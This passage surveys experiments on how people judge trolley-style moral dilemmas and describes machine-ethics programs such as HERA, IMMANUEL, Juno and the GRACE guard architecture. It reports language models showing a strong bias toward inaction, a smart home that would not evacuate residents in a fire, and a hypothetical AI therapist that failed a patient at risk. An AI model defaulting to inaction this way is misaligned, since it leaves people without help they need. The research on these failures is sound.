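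They modelled two more dilemmas. In the pregnancy dilemma, doctors can save a woman's triplets with a treatment that kills her, or withhold it and lose the triplets. The equations are the same as in the switch case, but with three lives at stake instead of five. In the hijacked plane dilemma, the military can shoot down an airliner that terrorists are about to crash into a populated area. This dilemma has the same structure as the boat case, because the passengers die whatever the military does. They predicted that people would find the trolley and pregnancy dilemmas equally hard, and harder than the boat and plane dilemmas.

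The experiment left out the plane dilemma. Sixty people recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw the other three dilemmas in pairs. For each pair, they chose the harder decision, assuming they should aim to save lives, then used a slider to rate how much harder it was, from 0 ("hardly more difficult") to 100 ("extremely more difficult").

| Pair | Which one people chose as harder | Mean slider rating by those who chose it |
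|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | pregnancy 30, trolley 30 | 72 and 60 |
| Pregnancy and boat | pregnancy 38, boat 22 | 58 and 51 |
| Trolley and boat | trolley 44, boat 16 | 50 and 44 |

Participants chose as predicted. Kuhnert and colleagues report a significant difference for the trolley and the boat (p ≤ .001) and for pregnancy and the boat (p ≤ .05). The second result is borderline, since an exact two-sided test of 38 against 22 gives p ≈ .052. The slider ratings did not differ significantly within any pair.

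Those ratings suggest that the even split in the first row arose because half of the people found the pregnancy dilemma much harder and half found the trolley dilemma much harder. If they had found the two about equally hard, they should have picked one more or less at random and left the slider near 0. Instead, they gave this pair the highest ratings of all.

Both checks use only the outcomes, so the prediction doesn't depend on causal links, despite the paper's title. The trolley case differs from the boat case because throwing the switch kills someone who would otherwise have lived, whereas the heaviest man drowns in any case. By the same reasoning, the switch and footbridge cases should be equally hard, since they have the same outcomes. The experiment therefore doesn't test the causal part of the model.

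People's judgements also bear on how to model the boat dilemma. If the modeller splits the heaviest man's death into "drowns at once" and "drowns with the boat", the two checks disagree about the boat as they do about the trolley, so people should find the two dilemmas equally hard. Participants found the boat easier, which fits better with a model that has a single variable for his death. But the experiment included only one dilemma of this kind, so some other feature of the boat dilemma could also explain the difference.

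Kuhnert and colleagues call their results preliminary and ask for a replication with balanced materials and more participants. A poster abstract by the same four researchers, *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (2018), has the same three dilemmas, number of participants and pattern of results, but omits the counts. It may well describe the same data. These results give some support to Lindner and colleagues' suggestion that a robot could treat disagreement between its principles as a sign to hesitate, but the support is limited because the majority was only 38 to 22.

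### Causal paths and the order of the cases

People give very different ratings to the switch and footbridge cases when they judge what the bystander should do, although the difficulty study would have grouped the two cases together. *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) starts from another odd finding, that people become less willing to throw the switch if they have just read the footbridge case, while reading the switch case first doesn't change their view of the push.

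Wiegmann and Waldmann use the causal graph to explain why the order of the cases matters. In the switch case, one path runs from the action to the rescue and another to the workman's death, so people can attend to either, and they normally attend to the rescue. In the footbridge case, the only path to the rescue goes through the heavy man's death, so people cannot think about the rescue without thinking about the death. Someone who judges the footbridge case first can keep attending to the killing in the switch case, which also has a path that leads only to a death. In the other order, people cannot keep attending to the rescue alone, because the footbridge case has no path that leads only to the rescue. Wiegmann and Waldmann expect one case to affect the next only if both have the same kind of path available and people normally rate the two cases differently.

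Testing this required a case that people would approve of and that would be as resistant to influence as the footbridge. In the reversed footbridge, three people stand on the track, and their bodies would stop the train before it reached a man further along. Pushing the three off the track saves them but lets the train go on to kill the man, so his death results from the rescue.

Participants, recruited online in the UK, rated whether someone should carry out the action, from 1 ("certainly no") to 6 ("certainly yes"). In most versions, the action would save three people.

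| Case rated | Paired with | Rating when first | Rating when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | footbridge | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Footbridge | switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | reversed footbridge | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| Reversed footbridge | switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Footbridge | reversed footbridge | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Reversed footbridge | footbridge | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Switch, 1,000 saved | footbridge, 1,000 saved | 4.94 | 3.66 |
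| Footbridge, 1,000 saved | switch, 1,000 saved | 3.08 | 3.37 |

The first three pairings had 172, 135 and 138 participants, after Wiegmann and Waldmann excluded people who failed a simple logic question, rushed or didn't finish. Only ratings of the switch case changed with the order of the cases. Their fall after the footbridge case is large and clearly significant. Their rise after the reversed footbridge case is small, and significant only in a one-sided test (two-sided p = .07).

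The versions with 1,000 lives tested a rival explanation, that people change their minds about the switch merely because they are less sure of it. Raising the number of lives moved ratings of the footbridge case towards the middle of the scale and ratings of the switch case towards the top. If the rival explanation were right, this should have reversed the direction of influence between the two cases, but it did not.

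In another experiment, 532 people read stories without trolleys. For example, a bystander at a fire could use an injured man as a battering ram to free three others, or press a button that put out the fire but suffocated him. People rated a story in which the death was a side effect 3.87 on average when they read it first, and 3.33 when they read it after one in which the death was a means. Ratings for stories in which the death was a means hardly changed with the order (2.60 and 2.69). The pattern held when the two stories came from different settings, such as a fire followed by a shark attack.

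Finally, Wiegmann and Waldmann asked people to rate the action from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). The switch case scored 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 when it came after the footbridge case, which scored about 2.5 in either order. This is the best evidence for their explanation because it measures the shift of attention itself.

These ratings agree with HERA's condition on means, which forbids the push and permits both the switch and the reversed footbridge. But the condition forbids the push however many lives it would save, whereas the push's rating when presented first rose significantly, from 2.41 with three lives at stake to 3.08 with 1,000. Adding up lives would not explain the ratings either, because the push still scored almost two points below the switch with 1,000 lives at stake. The weaker principle that Quinn and McMahan favour, on which harming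 someone as a means needs a stronger justification, fits the ratings better.

No permissibility check can reproduce the effect of order, because its inputs don't include the case someone read a minute earlier. A modeller who set the utilities to match survey answers could therefore get different numbers depending on the order of the questions. The effect also matters for philosophers such as Thomson, who treats the bystander's permission to throw the switch as something to explain. Among people who had just read about the footbridge, however, approval of throwing the switch averaged 3.51, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

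The design has a confound, because in every story where the death is a means, the agent also attacks or handles the victim. He pushes him, rams a door with him, shoots him off a pier or pulls him into poisonous gas. In the matching stories, the agent throws a switch, presses a button or makes a noise. The reversed footbridge shows that people don't object to pushing as such, but in that story the agent pushes the people who benefit. So some of the gap between people's judgements of means and side effects may come from how the agent treats the victim's body.

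### Longer chains

People's moral judgements can also depend on the number of steps between an act and a harm. Engelmann (2022), in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, reports that people can be more lenient when a chain of events leads from the act to the harm than when the act causes it directly. According to Engelmann, a chain can seem like a weaker connection. People then think the agent was less able to foresee the harm, and they judge both the act and the agent less severely.

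HERA's equations cannot represent weak causal connections. The care robot's lie causes Mr Smith's recovery through four equations, and adding more steps would not make the recovery less certain. Probabilities make the effect of a longer chain easy to represent. If each of four steps follows from the last with probability 0.9, the final result has a probability of about 0.66. Suppose that result is a harm that would not otherwise occur, and that avoiding it would place no extra burden on the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula then gives a blameworthiness of about 0.66, compared with 0.9 for a single step.

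Separating the heavy man's death from the collision reverses the double-effect verdict, but it makes his death no less likely and no harder to foresee. If Engelmann's explanation is right, the extra step should not change people's judgements.

Engelmann also tested a computational model that uses how good or bad people find an action's consequences to predict whether they will judge the action permissible. The model accounted well for their judgments in two experiments. This result is a reason to measure the utilities of the people whose judgments one wants to predict, since they may not count each life as 1, as HERA's examples usually do.

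### Intentions that observers infer

The loop case distinguishes means from side effects more cleanly than the footbridge case does, because the bystander throws the same switch as in the original case and touches nobody. Mikhail found that people judge throwing the switch less permissible in the loop case than in the original. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues explain this difference by the intentions observers attribute to the bystander (*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, 2015).

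They draw the choice as an influence diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes for decisions and utilities. They test for intention by removing parts of the diagram and checking whether the agent's best plan would change. This is close to Kleiman-Weiner's later definition with Halpern, which fixes the values of those parts instead of removing them. Their test likewise implies that the bystander in the loop case intends the trolley to hit the man, though not to kill him.

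Observers seldom know what an agent wants, so in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model they infer it from the agent's action. An observer starts with a probability for each possibility, such as that the agent values everyone equally, cares more about family or wants to kill, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing what the agent does.

A large behavioural study varied how many people were on each track and who they were. When the agent diverted a trolley from one stranger towards two others, participants judged this highly impermissible and inferred that the agent meant to kill the two. If the one person was the agent's brother, participants judged the same act permissible and inferred that the agent was putting family first and did not intend the two deaths. The inference can also go against the agent, since someone who sacrifices a brother to save two strangers might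 be impartial or might have wanted the brother dead.

The 2015 model turns these inferences into a predicted degree of permissibility between 0 and 1. It combines two scores:

- intention score = 1 / (1 + exp(−7(x − 0.7))), where x is the probability that the agent did not intend harm;
- lives score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3d)), where d is the number of lives saved minus the number lost.

The final prediction is a weighted average of the two. With these settings, suspicion counts for a lot:

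| Probability that the agent intended harm | Intention score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

A 50% chance that the agent meant harm is enough to lower the score to 0.20. By comparison, the lives score is 0.77 for a choice that saves five people and kills one, and 0.50 for a choice that saves as many people as it kills.

HERA's double-effect check cannot give both verdicts in the brother cases if every life counts as 1. Saving one person and killing two adds up to −1, so the action fails the fifth condition whoever the one person is. A modeller could value the brother's survival at +3, which makes the total +1, but this would mean that the brother is morally worth more than two strangers. Participants may have thought only that a sibling can be forgiven for acting as if he were worth more. Here too, the model needs separate numbers for what the agent wants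 and what is morally good.

Another of their cases involves a two-step plan. One person is on the main track and five are on a side track, from which a second switch leads to an empty track. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but an agent who also intends to throw the second switch will save everybody. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to permit the first step because of that intention. A utilitarian check that considers only the first step, and assumes nothing about the second, would forbid it, just as it would forbid a surgeon's first cut.

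If people do let an agent's intentions affect what they think the agent may do, they don't separate permissibility from the agent's reasons as Scanlon recommends. Scanlon can accept this without changing his view, since he already holds that people confuse the two. FitzPatrick's version of double effect, in which permissibility need not depend on the agent's actual intentions, fits the judgments less well, but FitzPatrick could make the same reply.

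### Language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might have picked up the same distinctions. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the models' answers with people's. In their first study, they gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models, which either gave advice or played the part of a participant. The preprint names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set cost-benefit reasoning against moral rules.

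The models were more altruistic than people in the dilemmas about self-interest. In the other dilemmas, Cheung and colleagues report, they showed a stronger omission bias, usually endorsing inaction over action. A second, preregistered study with 490 people replicated this and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency people didn't have. These models' advice therefore depended on how the question was worded. A "no" to "Should I throw the switch?" means leaving it alone, while a "no" to "Should I leave the switch alone?" means throwing it.

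PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in everyday situations, such as whether to help a roommate. Human participants showed neither bias in those situations. People's preference for omissions may therefore be confined to more serious choices, which weakens the case for building a general preference for omissions into a causal model because people have one.

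A language model with a strong omission bias gives advice similar to that of the do-no-harm principle, which always permits doing nothing, but the model may not be tracking which acts cause harm. Omission bias also isn't evidence that the model distinguishes harm used as a means from harm as a side effect, because a preference for inaction counts equally against throwing the switch and pushing the man in trolley problems. Testing for that distinction requires comparing two harmful actions with the same outcomes.

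The footbridge and the ordinary trolley case make such a pair, though an imperfect one. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced the human pattern for "personal" and "impersonal" dilemmas, in which people are less willing to push someone onto the tracks than to redirect a trolley. This comparison has the same confound as Wiegmann and Waldmann's stories, because the personal version involves both a harm used as a means and a push. These cases are also among the most discussed in moral philosophy, so a language model may simply have learned the usual answers. GPT-3.5 and the models that Cheung and colleagues tested are now very old, so these results may not hold for current systems.

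The way researchers ask the questions is a further problem. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier claims about the models' moral judgements cannot stand. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) nevertheless gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the same wording and response format as people, to allow a direct comparison, and checked for such biases in supplementary tests. This is a sensible compromise, but the comparison is fair only if the wording affects people and models equally.

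Presentation also affects people's judgements, as the fall from 4.40 to 3.51 in the switch case shows. But the footbridge case gives them a reason to reconsider killing one person to save several, which a change of label does not. Testing whether a language model responds to causal structure would require varying the labels, order and phrasing while changing a single equation, to see which changes affect the answer.

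## Programs that reason with these models

HERA's equations and values are in a file that people can read and edit, and its verdict follows from them by fixed rules. A language model answers moral questions without an explicit causal model that people can inspect. HERA's developers, some working with other researchers, have since built on it to explain verdicts, hold conversations about ethics and check that a program behaves as intended.

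### From a model file to a verdict

HERA is a Python package, though the University of Edinburgh's slides mention a second version in the programming language Prolog. Its core is a model checker, which takes a model and a logical formula and works out whether the formula is true in the model. Lindner and Bentzen demonstrate it on Kant's suicide case. In the same format, the case in which Bob gives Alice flowers only to please Celia looks like this:

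```
{
"actions": ["give_flowers"],
"background": [],
"consequences": ["alice_happy", "celia_happy"],
"patients": ["Bob", "Alice", "Celia"],
"mechanisms": {"alice_happy": "give_flowers",
               "celia_happy": "alice_happy"},
"affects": {"give_flowers": [],
            "alice_happy": [["Alice", "+"]],
            "celia_happy": [["Celia", "+"]]},
"goals": {"give_flowers": ["celia_happy"]}
}
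```

"Mechanisms" are the structural equations, and "affects" lists who gains or loses from what. The user loads the file and chooses an action by setting "give_flowers" to true. The program works through the equations and finds that Alice is happy and that Celia is therefore happy too. The user can then query the model. By Lindner and Bentzen's definitions, the answers are:

| Query | Answer | Why |
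|---|---|---|
| Is Alice treated as a means (Reading 1)? | true | her happiness affects her and brings about the goal |
| Is Alice treated as an end? | false | no goal is good for her |
| Does the action pass the Kantian check? | false | she is a means but not an end |

If the user adds "alice_happy" to the goals and reloads the file, the second and third answers become "true". HERA includes ready-made formulas for its principles, and users can also write their own.

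The library is used in teaching. The Edinburgh class works through the flowers case and then asks students to model the suicide and false-promise cases themselves. Course material from the University of Freiburg lists HERA alongside the documentation for Furhat, a talking robot.

The other worked example in the Edinburgh class comes from an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues. A robot protects people (played by other robots) by moving in front of them when they are about to enter a dangerous area. This causes them slight discomfort, but they turn away. When two people are equally far from the robot, it may dither between them and save neither. A permissibility check alone would not fix this, because it gives both rescues the same verdict in a symmetrical model. The robot also needs a rule for choosing between permitted options, even if it just picks one at random.

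The modeller must also decide whether the discomfort causes people to turn away. If it does, it is a bad means to a good result, and the principle of double effect forbids the rescue. If people turn away because the robot is in their path, the discomfort is a side effect.

### Extracting the reasons for a verdict

"Forbidden" is not much of an explanation, and printing the whole formula is not much better. Lindner and Möllney therefore add a program that picks out the parts of the formula responsible for the verdict. It looks for two kinds of reason:

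- A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts, all true in the situation, that together guarantee the verdict.
- A necessary reason is a smallest claim that has to be true for the verdict to hold. If it were false, the verdict would be different.

Logicians call these prime implicants and prime implicates. Lindner and Möllney illustrate them with a formula equivalent to this one:

(x and y) or (x and y and z) or (x and z).

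To find the sufficient reasons, the program first lists every combination of truth values that makes the formula true. There are three: x, y and z are all true, only z is false, or only y is false. The program then drops facts from each combination as long as the rest still guarantee the formula. When only z is false, it can drop z, because x and y are enough whatever z is, but it can't drop x or y, because neither is enough alone. The candidates are therefore "x and y" and "x and z". If z is in fact false, only "x and y" can be an explanation.

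To find the necessary reasons, the program does the same with the negation of the formula and then negates the results. The formula is false if x is false, or if y and z are both false. The necessary reasons are therefore "x" and "y or z".

Lindner and Möllney apply this to a case in which a trolley threatens one person and pulling a lever would send it towards another. The do-no-harm check forbids pulling the lever. The sufficient reason is that the second person's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each part of that reason is also a necessary reason, because pulling the lever would be permissible if either part were false.

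To give a shorter explanation, the program looks for a necessary reason whose parts all appear in a single sufficient reason, an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. The do-no-harm check permits refraining, and the short explanation is "refraining does not cause the death of person 1". This is true only because HERA's modellers never put "refrain" into an equation, but a listener could easily mistake that modelling convention for a fact about the trolley case.

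The method runs into trouble when two things are each enough for the verdict. Suppose that pulling the lever kills both people:

| Kind of reason | What the program finds |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | the first death is bad and pulling causes it |
| Sufficient | the second death is bad and pulling causes it |
| Necessary | the first death is bad, or the second is |
| Necessary | pulling causes the first death, or it causes the second |
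| Necessary | the first death is bad, or pulling causes the second |
| Necessary | the second death is bad, or pulling causes the first |

Every necessary reason mentions both deaths, while each sufficient reason mentions only one, so no short explanation exists. Most people would say that pulling the lever is wrong because it kills two people. The program cannot give that as a sufficient reason, because one death is enough and the other is superfluous. Lindner and Möllney conclude that a program that turns reasons into sentences must be ready to use the other two kinds. Giving both sufficient reasons would come closest to the ordinary answer.

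In that example, each death has one cause, but the verdict has two sufficient grounds. When a death has two sufficient causes, the but-for test may identify neither, and the explanation will then be wrong too. For the overloaded boat, the do-no-harm check permits the crew to throw the heaviest man into the sea, and the explanation could be that doing so does not cause his death. This follows from the model, but few people would accept it.

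Extracting reasons is also much slower than reaching a verdict. The program can explain very quickly why refraining is permissible under do-no-harm, but under double effect the explanation takes several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, even with only two people and one lever. The program lists every prime implicant, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Lindner and Möllney suggest better algorithms, including some for principles whose formulas have a simple form, such as do-no-harm.

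### A robot that argues about lying

The 2017 version of HERA already had a quicker and cruder way to explain its verdicts. Along with the verdict, its model checker outputs which conditions of a principle an action meets or fails. Lindner and colleagues use this output in IMMANUEL, a humanoid robot with a stock of causal agency models, a set of principles, and a database of gestures and sentence patterns. If the topic is lying to Mr Smith and the principle is double effect, the output shows that the condition on means has failed, and the robot says that lying is not allowed because it would use a bad means. The gestures are meant to make the robot look as if it is thinking.

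In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), people talked to the robot IMMANUEL about whether lying was permissible in a particular situation. The robot first signalled uncertainty, then disagreed with the participant's view and asked the participant to justify that view. Having several principles helps the robot disagree, because with only one it might have no argument against people who agreed with its verdict.

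At the start, participants who leaned towards utilitarian judgments were more certain of their view than those who leaned towards deontological ones. By the end, the difference had disappeared. That could mean the conversation made the first group less certain, that defending their view made the second group more certain, or both.

People in both groups argued for and against lying, so a person's general moral outlook did not settle what they thought about this lie. Two utilitarians can disagree if they expect different consequences or value them differently, and HERA can represent that by giving them different models. According to the abstract published by the IEEE, the variety of arguments also means that social robots should represent moral reasons in finer detail.

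The study had the robot disagree with participants by design, so it does not show whether people accept HERA's verdicts. Lindner and colleagues make the more modest claim that talking to IMMANUEL can help some people become aware of their own moral standpoints, which requires the robot's arguments to be worth answering but not necessarily convincing.

### Juno and what verification can prove

Juno is a version of HERA rebuilt in MCAPL, a framework for proving properties of programs that make decisions. Dennis and Fisher use "model checking" differently from HERA's developers. HERA's model checker evaluates a formula in one causal model, while MCAPL's explores every way a program could run and checks that a stated property holds in all of them.

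Juno can also change its values when circumstances change. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes this with pairs of a condition and an update. When the condition becomes true, the program applies the update to its rules or utilities. In her version of the smart home, for example, the utility of people being able to see is 0 in one context and 2 in another. Before relying on such a system, people have to check it in every context.

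Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property to verify: that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, and that the theory and the numbers give the expected answer in chosen scenarios. Their worked examples of successful verification come from systems other than Juno, but they show the difference well.

In the first example, a robot chooses between tasks that would keep a person away from danger, and it ranks them by Asimov's three laws: protect humans, obey orders, protect yourself. Under each law, one task can be better than another, worse or equally good, so two tasks and three laws give 27 cases, and a third task adds many more. The model checker went through all the combinations and confirmed, for instance, that the robot chose a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. This proves that the program follows Asimov's laws, but it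 is not evidence that a robot should follow them.

The second example is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The outcomes to avoid, from most to least serious, are harm to people, harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The aircraft may be able to land in a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty field or on an empty road. Dennis and Fisher checked every combination of available landing places and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft used the road only when no empty field was available. In this example, they had to decide beforehand what the right answer was.

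The smart home that would not evacuate is a failure of the second kind. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house would always evacuate people in a fire, by day or night. A program can apply the principle of double effect correctly and still leave everyone inside, so proving the implementation correct would not have revealed the problem.

Scenario checks work best when the right answer is obvious, such as that a house should evacuate in a fire. People disagree about the footbridge dilemma, so there is no expected answer to test against, and Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that such dilemmas make correctness hard to define. Testing a system on undisputed cases is still useful, especially if its values can change. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could rerun standard scenarios after each change and flag any preferences that conflict with ordinary ethics.

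Proofs of either kind also depend on assumptions about the world. Dennis describes a robot that should keep a person from falling into a hole. She and her colleagues could prove that the person would be safe as long as the robot always found a safe path to anyone it believed to be in danger. Where such a guarantee is unrealistic, one can calculate a probability instead, as they did for the same robot.

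### Who writes the model

Verification can catch a bad model, but someone still has to write the models. Dennis lists "knowledge engineering", putting knowledge into a form that a program can use, among her open questions. The work on HERA and Juno reports no use outside research and teaching. One likely reason is the labour of building models, since a household robot would need a new one for almost every situation it met.

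Lindner and colleagues hoped that robots would eventually acquire their own models by watching people or talking to them. Their method for updating beliefs about whether cake and death are good is a step toward this, but it does not change the model's equations.

Learning the equations by observation is harder. An equation with three true-or-false inputs has eight possible input combinations and therefore 256 possible forms, but an observer sees only the combinations that occur. In the footbridge case, someone who watched many people push or refrain would learn who dies after each choice. They would not learn whether the man's death stops the trolley or merely follows from the collision that does, because both models predict the same observations. Double effect forbids the push only if the death itself stops the trolley.

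Dialogue is more promising, because a robot can ask what would have happened if the man had survived. A language model could also draft the equations from a written description, using common sense learned from text. This would save most of the typing but much less of the checking, because a language model could easily write equations that look as sensible as those in the smart-home model and give equally bad results.

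Both footbridge models predict the right outcomes, so a test of such drafts should also check what each model predicts under interventions, such as saving the man after the push. Some parts of a model have no agreed answer, including the utilities and whether "refrain" belongs in an equation. For those parts, a high score would show only that the language model's choices matched those of whoever wrote the reference answers.

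### GRACE and permission from explicit reasons

One alternative is to start with a small set of moral rules and correct them as mistakes come to light. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), propose a system of this kind, meant to work with an AI agent of almost any design. They object that most agents combine their goals and their moral limits in a single decision procedure, so nobody can inspect or challenge the limits separately. GRACE splits the work between three modules:

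- The moral module works out which types of action are permissible, such as "report the risk".
- The decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action, such as calling a particular number.
- The guard blocks the action if it does not belong to a permitted type.

The moral module uses a logic of reasons developed by John Horty, whose logic of agency was also used in developing causal agency models. Under each rule, a kind of fact counts in favour of a type of action, and some rules take priority over others. A human overseer, committee or other "moral advisor" can object to something the agent did, naming the type of action it should have taken and the reason. The module then revises its rules.

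Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist, though they stress that they do not endorse the hasty use of AI in therapy. The therapist starts with a rule to protect sensitive data and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's express wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module treats the location as sensitive, so the system protects it and does nothing effective to help. The advisor objects, and the module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm, which takes priority over protecting data.

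| Situation | Rules that decide it | What is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Patient announces self-harm, before the correction | protect data | protecting the location |
| The same message, after the correction | report harm, above protecting data | reporting the risk |
| Patient also asks the therapist not to intervene | report harm and follow wishes, with no ranking between them | either one |

In the last row, the decision-making module has to choose. It may estimate how great the danger is and whether an intervention would succeed, but it may also consider what serves its own objective. So the module that was supposed to handle only practical matters makes the hardest moral decision. If it decides to report the risk, the guard can still stop it from calling a non-emergency number.

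The example also shows a drawback of learning from mistakes, in that the advisor corrects the system only after it has failed a patient in danger. Jahn and colleagues accept that the rules can be only as good as the feedback. Anyone writing a causal agency model must at least think about consequences in advance.

GRACE handles conflicts of duty better than HERA's deontological check, which can express only absolute bans. GRACE can rank preventing harm above keeping a secret and still treat the secret as a reason to stay silent when nobody is at risk. It can also justify a verdict by citing the facts, rules and priorities that produced it, without a long search for prime implicants.

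However, its rules contain no structural equations, so they cannot by themselves distinguish a harm used as a means from a side effect. The causal question comes up elsewhere, when the guard has to decide whether a specific action amounts to, say, reporting a risk. Jahn and colleagues say that under uncertainty this check may be probabilistic at best. A designer could combine the two approaches by using a causal model to establish that a harm is a means, then treating this as a strong reason against the action.

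GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, one for agents trained by reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues are developing a full open-source version. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance slows the agent down or makes it worse at its task, how reliably the agent follows the rules, and how well the system learns from the advice of real human overseers.
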